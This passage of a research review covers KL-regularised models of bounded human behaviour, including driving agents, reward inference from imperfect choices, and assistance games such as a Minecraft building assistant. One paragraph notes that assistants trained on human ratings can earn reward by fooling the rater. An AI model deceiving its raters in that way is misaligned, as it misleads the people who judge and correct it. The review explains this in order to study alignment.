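| Self-play with penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

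Ordinary self-play agents collided three times as often when driving among recorded drivers as among copies of themselves. With the penalty, they collided with recorded drivers about half as often and reached more destinations, but they still collided at least as often as the clone. This comparison makes the clone look safer than it is, because the clone left the road in 19% of these tests, and the simulator removes any car that leaves the road, so it can't go on to hit anything else.

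The agents also avoided some of the clone's faults. Replaying the recorded drivers' actions put the car off the road more than 12% of the time, because the researchers had to estimate those actions from noisy positions. Penalised agents left the road only 2–4% of the time in the training scenes. The reward corrected errors in the reference policy, much as it removed the blunder in the chess example.

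In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) replaced the small clone with a large traffic model trained on many more human journeys. During training, this model had access to the whole scene, while each agent could observe only its own surroundings. On a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, their agents scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.716 for their version of Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method. The best pure imitation model scored 0.766, but it was about 50 times larger and ran a tenth as fast.

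Their experiments also show why it matters to use the whole KL divergence. Its negative can be written as

−KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log ρ(a) + H(π),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. The first term rewards an agent for actions that people often take, and the second rewards it for keeping its behaviour varied. Chang and colleagues tried using only the first term alongside the reward for reaching the destination, and realism was no better than without it (0.69 against 0.70). With the KL penalty, it rose to 0.73. If 60% of drivers turn left at a junction and 40% turn right, the first term alone favours agents that always turn left.

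### A little human data in sixty years of practice

The 2024 agents trained in a slow simulator on only 200 scenes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a much faster simulator to give their agents the equivalent of about 63 years of driving. They also added a one-point penalty for colliding or leaving the road, and called the method spiced self-play. They varied how much human driving the clone had learned from.

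The table gives results among recorded road users in 10,000 scenes that the agents had not seen. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other road user was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards them.

| Method | Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
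| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the penalty cut the at-fault collision rate to a third of that for ordinary self-play, and to less than half of that for an imitation model trained on 52 days of data. The remaining collisions were also milder, with the change in speed at impact exceeding 15 miles per hour in 2% of them, compared with 23% for ordinary self-play.

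After learning from 30 minutes of data, the clone finished only 37% of its journeys without hitting anything or leaving the road, but it was evidently still good enough to give the agent a rough model of how people drive. Ordinary self-play agents finished their journeys in 3.8 seconds on average, while penalised agents took 6.4 seconds, kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions. An agent that discounts later rewards gains more reward by arriving sooner, and the penalty made up for the lack of any reward for driving at a normal pace.

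With 10 minutes of data, the penalty raised total collisions from 2.7% to 3.9%, although fewer were the agent's fault. Subtracting at-fault collisions from the total leaves 0.6% for ordinary self-play, 2.5% with 10 minutes of data and 1.3% with 30 minutes. This may be because slower agents get hit from behind by recorded drivers, who cannot brake for them. Real drivers would often brake, but unexpected slowing can cause real accidents too, so it would be wrong to dismiss all of these collisions as flaws in the test.

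The figure of 30 minutes also leaves out some of the human data, because it counts only the actions that the clone imitated. Self-play used road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. This information is easier to collect than good records of driving, but it affected the results. When the researchers used only ten of these scenes and kept the same 30-minute clone, at-fault collisions rose from 0.7% to 14%.

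### Drivers who cannot react

A recorded driver follows the same path whatever the agent does, whereas a human driver might respond to a merging agent by slowing down to let it in, speeding up to close the gap, or hesitating. A test with recorded traffic therefore measures whether the agent can fit around behaviour that has already happened. An agent that drives like the original driver has an advantage, because the recorded traffic was responding to that driver.

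Cornelisse and Vinitsky accept that only real driving can show whether an agent is compatible with human drivers. The 2026 study partly addresses this by adding simulated drivers that follow simple rules for keeping their distance. It used the 200 scenes in which the paths of the tested car and other road users crossed most often. When the tested car drove among recorded road users in these scenes, its at-fault collision rate was 4.9% with ordinary self-play, 2.6% with self-play using the penalty and 30 minutes of data, and 2.7% with the imitation model. The penalised agent's lead over imitation had therefore almost disappeared.

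With the rule-following drivers, who do react, the penalty reduced at-fault collisions only from 3.8% to 2.8%. With three hours of human data, the rate was 3.6%. These drivers aren't people either, and they have no human conventions for the agent to match. Still, because the improvement was smaller and less regular, the threefold reduction among recorded drivers may not carry over to a real road.

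Agents that closely match recorded driving still need to be tested with people. In the 2026 study, the imitation model had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725 for the penalised agents, but it collided more. Chang and colleagues found that the benchmark can also penalise sensible driving. In one case, the recorded driver turned into a car park and the agent safely drove straight on, which lowered the agent's score. An agent could also score better by leaving the road where faulty sensor data made a recorded car appear to do so.

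Of these projects, only the Diplomacy tournament and the Hanabi experiments tested agents with live people. Both games have fixed rules, and a misunderstanding loses points. The human players either knew they were in an experiment with an artificial agent or had agreed to play one.

### Whether people play this way

There is only limited evidence that people trade reward against departure from a default. Adding the penalty to search clearly improved on the clone's predictions in chess and Go, but not in Diplomacy. In driving, the 2024 agents followed the recorded paths less closely than their own clone did. Elsewhere, the penalty mostly made strong agents more human-like, which is not the same as predicting people better than imitation can.

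Even the chess results do not measure a mental cost, because the best c for predicting players rated 1900 depends on the weaknesses of the Maia network as well as on the players. Suppose a commuter behaves exactly as the KL-penalised model says and, given her default and λ = 1, takes the new road on 33% of mornings. A perfect clone of her would also take it on 33%. If a modeller used that clone as the reference policy and applied the formula again at λ = 1, the formula would predict 58%, because it would count the advantage of the new road twice. Nothing can improve on a perfect clone's predictions, so search helps only where the clone has failed to learn what people do. Search might therefore improve a better network's predictions less, even for the same players.

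The results also do not single out KL divergence. Tree search penalises KL(ρ‖π), while piKL-Hedge penalises KL(π‖ρ), and the two treat abandoned habits and new actions quite differently. Jacob and colleagues report that the exact form mattered less in their work than using some reasonable kind of regularised search. That is convenient for engineers, but it means that psychologists cannot infer from good predictions which penalty, if any, shapes people's behaviour.

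The chess data do support the more modest claim that people start from moves that look natural and revise them by looking ahead. Adding search improved predictions most for stronger players. When Jacob and colleagues added it to a clone of weaker players, it improved predictions of players above the clone's rating by even more, perhaps because part of getting better at chess is learning to find what the search finds. Search also helped more in slower games, where people have longer to look ahead. Without search, the clone came closest to human strength in bullet games, where people have almost no time to look ahead.

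## Inferring what people want from bounded behaviour

Chess players want to win, so a modeller can take the reward as given and study how people fall short of maximising it. Usually an observer doesn't know exactly what a person wants and has to infer it from her actions, which is called reward inference or inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But some of these travellers presumably took slower roads out of habit rather than preference.

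### Running the formula backwards

The best policy under a KL penalty is π(a) = ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(a) = λ log [π(a) / ρ(a)] + V,

where V = λ log Z is the same for every action. An observer who knows π, ρ and λ can therefore recover the differences between the action values.

At λ = 1, the commuter with three roads takes the usual road on 65% of mornings, the new one on 33% and the scenic one on 1.5%. The new road is really worth one unit more to her than the usual road, and the scenic road one unit less. The table shows the values an observer who knows λ would infer under different assumptions about her reference policy.

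| Assumed reference (usual / new / scenic) | New road minus usual | Scenic road minus usual |
|---|---|---|
| The true one: 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| A rough guess: 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.58 | −1.83 |
| Uniform | −0.67 | −3.77 |
| Her own behaviour: 0.65 / 0.33 / 0.015 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who assumes a uniform reference policy, as the Boltzmann-rational model does, concludes that she prefers the usual road by the equivalent of four minutes. In fact she would rather save the six minutes. The observer has mistaken the 1.67-unit bonus from her default for a preference. More data would only make the observer more confident in this mistake. After 100 mornings, the standard error would be about 0.2, which would put the wrong estimate three standard errors from zero.

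The rough guess at the reference policy does much better. The observer gets the sign right whenever the assumed policy makes the usual road more than about twice as likely as the new one.

Errors in λ do less damage. If the reference policy is right but the observer assumes λ = 2, all the inferred differences double, but the roads stay in the right order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for the maximal causal entropy model, which rewards randomness at every step and so corresponds to a uniform reference. A wrong weight on randomness is the only error in that model guaranteed to preserve the inferred ranking of policies. The scale of the differences still matters when an assistant has to weigh the commuter's time against, say, the price of a toll.

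When decisions follow one another, the observer wants the reward for each step rather than the action value. The same rearrangement gives

R(s,a) = λ log [π(a|s) / ρ(a|s)] + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The observer does not know V, and any function of the state can take its place. The resulting reward functions differ by potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing the ranking of policies. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer has the right discount factor and knows how actions change the state.

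### Every reward fits some default

Not knowing the reference policy at all is a much bigger problem. Whatever action values Q̂ an observer proposes, the reference policy

ρ̂(a) ∝ π(a) exp(−Q̂(a)/λ)

reproduces the behaviour exactly. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, ρ̂ equals π, and the commuter wants nothing and simply follows her default. Or perhaps she values the scenic road half an hour more than the others, but her default gives it a probability of only one in 10,000. Her choices are equally consistent with both stories.

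Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They call whatever turns a person's rewards into behaviour, including all of her biases, a *planner*. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Watching the person in more situations does not help, since the policy in the proof already covers every situation.

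Scientists faced with many theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd explanations need only a few more lines of code than the policy. One is a zero reward with a planner that ignores it. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

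They also point out that reversing the signs in any explanation of a person's behaviour leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Someone who imperfectly pursues what she wants behaves identically to someone who wants the exact opposite and imperfectly works against her own wants, and describing the second person takes only two extra minus signs. The KL formula has the same symmetry, because changing the signs of both Q and λ leaves Q/λ unchanged.

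A program's length depends on the programming language, and in a suitably contrived language the true explanation could be a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the true explanation would have to account for why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reversed explanation does not depend on this conjecture, so it is enough by itself to show that simplicity cannot identify what someone wants. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

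If two theories in physics make identical predictions, we can use either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, notes that no data will ever change the theories' relative probability. But the choice between theories of a person's preferences matters a great deal, because an assistant that accepted the reversed explanation would work against the person.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. The KL-penalised model with a positive λ is one such assumption. It rules out the reversed explanation, but the observer still has to find the reference policy.

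### Finding the reference policy

One way is to change how much is at stake. If an experimenter multiplies the stakes by k, the log odds of the new road against the usual one are

log [ρ(new)/ρ(usual)] + k [Q(new) − Q(usual)] / λ.

The experimenter can do this without knowing the commuter's values, for example by telling her that a coin toss will decide whether she gets the road she chose or a random one. This halves k, and her odds of choosing the new road fall from 0.51 to 0.31. The fall implies that she values the new road more, by one unit if λ is 1. Extrapolating to k = 0 gives the odds under her reference policy, 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19.

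This fails if the reference policy changes with the stakes. It also fails if she has a binding KL limit, because the experimenter would mistake her insensitivity to the stakes for indifference between the roads.

Economists have long varied prices and budgets for a similar purpose. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains the main result, Afriat's theorem. A shopper's purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function exactly when they never reveal a circular preference, such as bread over rice, rice over pasta and pasta over bread. Even when purchases pass this test, many utility functions fit them. The test also cannot detect every habit. A shopper who always spends two thirds of her budget on bread and a third on rice out of habit would pass at any prices, because some utility function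 makes those purchases optimal.

Time pressure offers another way, because it should raise λ. At λ = 2 the commuter would take the new road on 23% of mornings instead of 33%, and the usual one on 74% instead of 65%. An observer who saw both conditions could tell that she was making an effort to choose the new road. Lai and Gershman's key-pressing experiments provide some evidence that people fall back on their defaults when hurried. Outside the laboratory, however, a hurried commuter also has more reason to save time. If being late doubles both λ and the value of each minute, her choices don't change.

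An observer might also measure the reference policy directly from records of past behaviour, but these already reflect what the person wants. Using the commuter's present behaviour as the reference subtracts her preferences along with her default, so the last row of the table shows only zeros. Records from a time when both roads were equally fast would be better, if her default has not changed since.

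In the theory of policy compression, the reference is the person's average behaviour, which an observer can see. In the earlier example with keys A, B and C, the best policy for the third image presses the correct key, B, 53% of the time and A 47%. An observer who assumed a uniform reference policy would infer that B is worth only 0.10 points more than A for that image. The average behaviour over all three images is 78% A and 22% B, and using it as the reference gives the correct difference of one point.

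This method can recover only values that vary between situations. The commuter faces only one situation, so she would again look indifferent. The method also cannot estimate how bad key C is, because she never presses it.

All of these methods still need normative assumptions. Suppose the commuter takes the scenic road whenever time doesn't matter. An observer could attribute this to her default or to enjoyment of the view, and would advise her differently in each case.

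Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking at how a person reaches a decision could help us infer what they want. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think that she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better cards. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. We could tell them apart by reading her algorithm, which estimates her chances from the cards if she wants the money and from Bob's manner if she wants to flatter him. If Alice is human, we would first need to know what the signals in her brain represent.

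### How much errors in the model matter

No observer will have a perfect model of a person. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, and gives conditions under which this cannot happen. The paper measures the error in the model by the KL divergence of the person's true policy from the assumed one.

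Their negative result applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a hypothetical person who almost matches the model in every situation, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible. This person is much more likely than the model predicts to take exactly the recorded actions, but not the actions right next to them. Real people are unlikely to behave this way, since a driver who sometimes turns the wheel by 10.00 degrees will turn it by 10.01 degrees about as often.

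Their positive result excludes such cases by assuming that the policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if an action becomes less popular as some reward rises, it cannot become more popular again as that reward rises further. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve. Since the bound is on the squared error, halving the guaranteed error requires a quarter of the divergence. The guarantee is also weak when a person's choices are nearly certain, because c is then small. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails. They also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann.

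They show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the size of the bias when people are too short-sighted or have false beliefs about what actions do. For false beliefs, the bound includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The bound therefore guarantees little about people who plan far ahead.

In simulations, small errors in the model did lead to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. People misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated a clone trained on all these games as the true human policy, and the observer had to infer the position of the pad. As they blended more of the clone into the observer's model, the inferred position became more accurate. This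 is encouraging, but the test was easy. The observer had only one number to infer, and blending in the true policy always brings the model closer to it, whereas a modeller who corrects one bias and misses another might not get any closer.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in the assumed model of behaviour leave the inferred ranking of policies, or at least the best policy, unchanged. They find that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to more kinds of error than a model of perfect optimality. An observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational model ranks actions by how often the person takes them, and so finds the best policy whenever the person's most frequent action in each situation is also their best one. This condition fails for the commuter, whose most frequent action is not her best. None of the standard models is robust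 to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about the effects of actions.

In the later paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error in the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. This need not contradict the positive result, because the two teams measure errors in the reward differently.

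Suppose a commuter with no default values the new road 0.05 units more than the usual one, and an observer infers that she values it 0.05 units less. At λ = 1, the model predicts that she takes the new road on 51% of mornings under her true values and 49% under the inferred ones, so a tiny error in the model could cause the mistake. Hong and colleagues would record a squared error of only 0.01, while Skalse and Abate would record an error of 1, the largest possible, because the observer has the roads in the wrong order. Skalse and Abate criticise the squared error because it can be small even when the inferred order is wrong.

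How much the mistake matters depends on λ. If λ is 1, an assistant that recommended the wrong road would delay her by 18 seconds. If λ is 20, her choices imply that the roads differ by a whole unit, and the mistake would delay her by six minutes. When someone's choices are close to even, an observer therefore needs separate evidence of how strongly their preferences affect their choices.

Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that misjudging which options a person is choosing between can be catastrophic. In the KL-penalised model, this means misjudging which actions have zero reference probability. If the commuter has never heard of the new road, an observer who assumes she has will infer that she detests it.

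### Models of particular limits

The KL penalty represents every limit as a pull towards a default policy. Several other models describe the limit in more detail, so they predict more specific mistakes.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a general framework that includes the KL-penalised model as a special case. Its main example has separate penalties for departing from default actions, from default beliefs about how the world works, and from a default way of updating beliefs on new evidence. The researcher decides which quantities to fix and which to estimate. For example, a researcher could assume that a doctor wants accurate diagnoses at low cost, then estimate how flexible her decisions are and how optimistic her beliefs are. Fixing the reward in this way avoids the problem of unidentifiable rewards, so the approach is more useful for studying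 someone whose goals are agreed than for finding out what someone wants.

A person may also stop thinking too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) models her as running a step-by-step algorithm for a limited time, and estimates this time, or budget, together with her goals. A chess player with a small budget misses traps that are several moves away, even very damaging ones, whereas a Boltzmann-rational player is less likely to make a mistake the more damaging it is. The model matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting chess moves. The estimated budgets also correlated with players' skill and task difficulty, which suggests that they measure something real and do not just absorb errors.

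Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution (2022) models mistakes that a person makes consistently. The Boltzmann-rational model gives each choice its own random error, so every repetition counts as new evidence. Suppose a commuter takes the slower of two roads ten mornings in a row, and an observer is deciding whether that road is worth one unit more or one unit less to her than the other. At λ = 1, each morning multiplies the odds in favour of "more" by e, so ten mornings multiply them by about 22,000. If she chose once and then stuck to it, the ten mornings together should multiply the odds only by e. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore assign probabilities to whole policies, giving better policies higher probability, and update these probabilities as they watch the person act. In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, this predicted people's actions about as well as imitation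 did, with far less data. The reward was known, so the test showed that the model can learn people's consistent errors, but not that it can infer what they want.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) models a driver who cannot attend to everything on the road. She picks a set of objects, plans as if nothing else existed, and then drives on the road with all its objects. She is more likely to pick a set if it leads to a better plan and contains fewer objects, and she can have a bias towards or away from each kind of object. In one example, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over the first of two icy patches but avoids the second, while a driver with a strong bias drives over both and risks sliding into parked cars. An observer who assumed full attention might conclude that the strongly biased driver didn't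 mind the risk.

The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover those biases from 125 journeys each. They recovered a bias about traffic cones, which carried a small penalty if hit, more accurately than one about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was large enough that drivers attended to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias had little effect on their behaviour. The researchers also applied the method to recorded traffic scenes, but with artificial drivers. As in the Overcooked test, the reward was known in advance. To infer rewards and attention together, an observer would have to decide whether a driver had failed to see the ice or did not care about it.

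### People who are still learning

The models so far assume that a person's behaviour has settled. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is about someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

They first assume that her choices improve until the average enjoyment she misses per film approaches zero, which makes her a "no-regret" learner. An observer can then do well by assuming that her latest choice is the best one. If she misses a total of f(T) units of enjoyment over T choices, this observer misses at most 1 + f(T). But no method is guaranteed to find out *how much* she prefers thrillers, because once she watches only thrillers, a mild dislike of comedies looks the same as a strong one.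 For every method, there is some no-regret learner for whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to T.

Hong and colleagues then consider a learner whose estimates of her own enjoyment become accurate but whose choices remain Boltzmann-rational. She still watches comedies occasionally, and how often she does so shows how much less she likes them. An observer who knows λ can recover the values from these frequencies, with a guarantee on the error. They cite a related finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan that an observer who knows what kind of irrationality a person has can sometimes learn more from her than from someone who always chooses perfectly.

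These results are mathematical, and whether they apply to the commuter depends on her default. If the default follows her behaviour, as a habit does, she will eventually take the new road almost every morning, and the observer who copies her latest choice will be right. If the default stays fixed, she will keep losing about four minutes a morning compared with always taking the new road, and she will never be a no-regret learner. The method for Boltzmann-rational learners would settle on the values in the uniform row of the table, which rank the usual road above the new one.

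## Training assistants on a model of a bounded person

An observer's wrong ranking of the commuter's roads does harm only if somebody acts on it. A navigation assistant acts on its ranking every morning, and its advice also affects what it can learn about her next. Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) formalised this problem as what researchers now call an assistance game.

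In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, R(s, a, b; θ). Here a is the person's action, b is the assistant's action, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ and the assistant does not. The person's policy depends on the state and θ, while the assistant's policy can depend only on what has happened so far. The pair's joint score is

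J = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ; θ)].

Developers usually train language-model assistants on people's ratings of their responses, so a response that fools the rater gets as much reward as a good one. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual preferences, θ, which removes the incentive to fool the rater. When the assistant is unsure of θ, it also has a reason to ask a question or to wait and watch.

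Designers usually train the assistant by fixing a model of the person's policy and looking for the assistant that does best alongside it. Any error in that model affects everything the assistant learns. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the assistant's beliefs depend on the person's whole policy as well as on the action it has just seen. An assistant that wrongly assumed the commuter had no default would therefore mistake her default for a preference.

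In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) avoid modelling people by prescribing how both the person and the assistant should learn in a game that repeats many times. With their algorithms, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned, and they prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. But this requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm, which a commuter with a default will not do.

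### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The person can see a transparent blueprint of the house, but the assistant can't. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns the pair one point, whoever makes it, and each incorrect one loses a point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

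Assistants trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, soon learned to build almost nothing, because most guesses about an unknown house are wrong. The best of them built 7% of the house. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the house and the person's next action, and uses these predictions in a tree search to choose the assistant's actions. This assistant built 27% of the house, and with its help a simulated person placed or broke 158 blocks instead of 200.

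Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the simulated person. Two learned to build by seeking reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model was also rewarded for randomness, which makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three were behavioural clones, trained on people building alone, on people building with a human helper, or on both. The last three used piKL, which adds reward-seeking search to a clone. All the human data came from 18 sessions by five people, and half of the sessions included a helper.

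The table shows the two reward-seeking models and the versions of the clone and piKL that used all 18 sessions. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability a model gave to what the person did, so lower is better.

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | House built after 10 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
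| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, the clone typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 15%, piKL gave it 14%, AlphaZero 0.1%, and PPO about one in 200,000. The PPO result is strong evidence against that model but weaker evidence against Boltzmann rationality in general. The model finishes the house in ten minutes, so it is clearly less random than people are, and a larger reward for randomness might have improved its predictions.

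Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with piKL, although the clone predicted people's individual actions slightly better, as measured by cross-entropy. Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts each action in situations that real people have reached. During training, however, the simulated person acts for up to 1,500 steps, and each mistake changes the situation it faces next. The clone's small errors accumulated until it was building at half the human speed, so an assistant trained with it would learn to help somebody who gets stuck where people don't. The search in piKL corrects many of these errors.

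The close match to human speed partly results from tuning. The constant c in piKL's search sets how strongly the search favours the clone's actions. At c = 50, the simulated person predicted people better than at c = 30 (1.91) but had built only 65% of the house after ten minutes. At c = 10, it built faster than people did at first. The researchers chose 30 as a compromise. The piKL model also lost more accuracy when people had a helper, which is the situation that matters for training an assistant.

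They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-seeking models did worst. Three of the eight test partners were piKL models, which gave the piKL-trained assistants some advantage.

### Building with real people

In the experiment that followed, sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with a supervised baseline, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They did not know which helper they had. The baseline was a network trained first to predict builders' actions without seeing the blueprint, and then to imitate the human helper in the recorded sessions.

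Participants rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1 ± 0.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the baseline and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human expert (90% confidence intervals). They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other excess blocks.

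The result is encouraging for assistance games, but the baseline had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, so its low rating doesn't show how well imitation would do with more data. Only the simulations provide evidence of how much the choice of human model mattered, because no participant built with an assistant trained on the clone or on the PPO model. Every participant also had a blueprint, so the experiment didn't test whether the assistant could distinguish a builder's habits from what she wanted.

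Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language-model assistants in the same way, with another language model playing the person. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to assistants that ask clarifying questions. The assistant's model of the user differs from the model that plays the user in the tests. This makes the test fairer than using the same model for both, although the user is still simulated.

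### Learning a person's limits while helping her

A single model of "the person" ignores differences between people. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, estimate how forgetful a particular user is while she is acting. Their user walks through a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom tells her which arm of the T to choose, but at every step, each of her memories of the object has a probability θ of being lost. (Here θ stands for her limit instead of her goal, which the assistant knows.)

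The user plans as well as she can with the memory she has. At θ = 0 she looks once and walks straight to the correct arm. At 0.4 she looks for longer, at 0.7 she goes back to check, and at 1 she guesses without looking. An observer who assumed she had perfect memory might conclude that she goes back because she enjoys visiting the room.

The assistant keeps many guesses about θ and, for each one, many guesses about what the user currently remembers. After every step, it gives more weight to the guesses that made the user's latest action more likely. The average error in θ fell by 90% within 45 steps. Partway through one run, the method could not distinguish θ = 0.4 from θ = 0.6 because both values produce similar behaviour. According to the extended version of *More Than Irrational*, the estimates were also slower and less accurate when the user's actions were very random.

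An assistant trained with these estimates mostly left users alone if θ was 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful users more help, including reminders of what they had seen. It told the most forgetful users which way to go, since they would immediately forget a reminder. The users were all simulated with the same memory model that the assistant used to interpret them, and they trusted every reminder. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a limit when it models the right kind of limit and is given the goal. The method would still assign a value of θ to someone who behaved oddly for another reason.

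In later work on assistants that propose edits, Zhu and colleagues infer what the user wants and how hard she finds it to evaluate a change. They derive her response from a KL penalty with a default of rejecting proposals, so the log odds of acceptance are

(value gained) / λ − α g(d),

where d is the size of the change, g is a function that rises with size, and α measures how quickly the default turns against larger changes.

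A small edit reveals little about α because α hardly affects her answer, and a huge edit reveals little because she will almost certainly reject it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative edit is always one she is more likely to reject than accept. In one of their illustrations, she is equally likely to accept or reject an edit of size 2, but the most informative edit has a size of about 3, and she would accept it 17% of the time.

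In a simulated design task where changes were hard to evaluate, the assistant that planned further ahead reached the user's preferred design in 51.5% of trials, compared with 21.5% for the best assistant that looked only one proposal ahead. When changes were easy to evaluate, planning further ahead gave no advantage. The assistant's objective counts only the value of the final design, so proposing a change it predicts the user will reject uses up a turn but carries no penalty for the time the user spends checking it.

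### Habit, ideal choice or reward net of effort

These designers made different choices about whether the assistant's objective should include the person's effort. The Minecraft reward counts blocks regardless of who placed them, although the experiment measured success partly by how many actions the assistant saved people. The maze assistant receives a fixed penalty for each hint, partly to represent the user's mental load. The editing assistant takes the user's effort into account when predicting what she will do, but not when judging how good the outcome was for her.

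In the commuter example, the usual, new and scenic roads are worth 0, 1 and −1, her reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and λ is 1. Suppose her assistant can keep her on the usual road, leave her alone, offer spoken directions for the new road, or send her down the new road every morning. Suppose also that the directions make the new road easier to consider, changing her reference policy to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05.

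| What the assistant does | New road taken | Average reward | KL penalty | Reward net of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her on the usual road | 0% | 0 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| Leaves her alone | 33% | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Offers directions | 78% | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Sends her down the new road | 100% | 1.00 | 1.90 | −0.90 |

An assistant that serves a driver's habits keeps her on her usual road. One that aims for what she would choose without limits sends her down the new road, and one that maximises reward net of her effort offers directions. If the assistant could drive the car, the last two would both choose the new road, because it would take her no effort.

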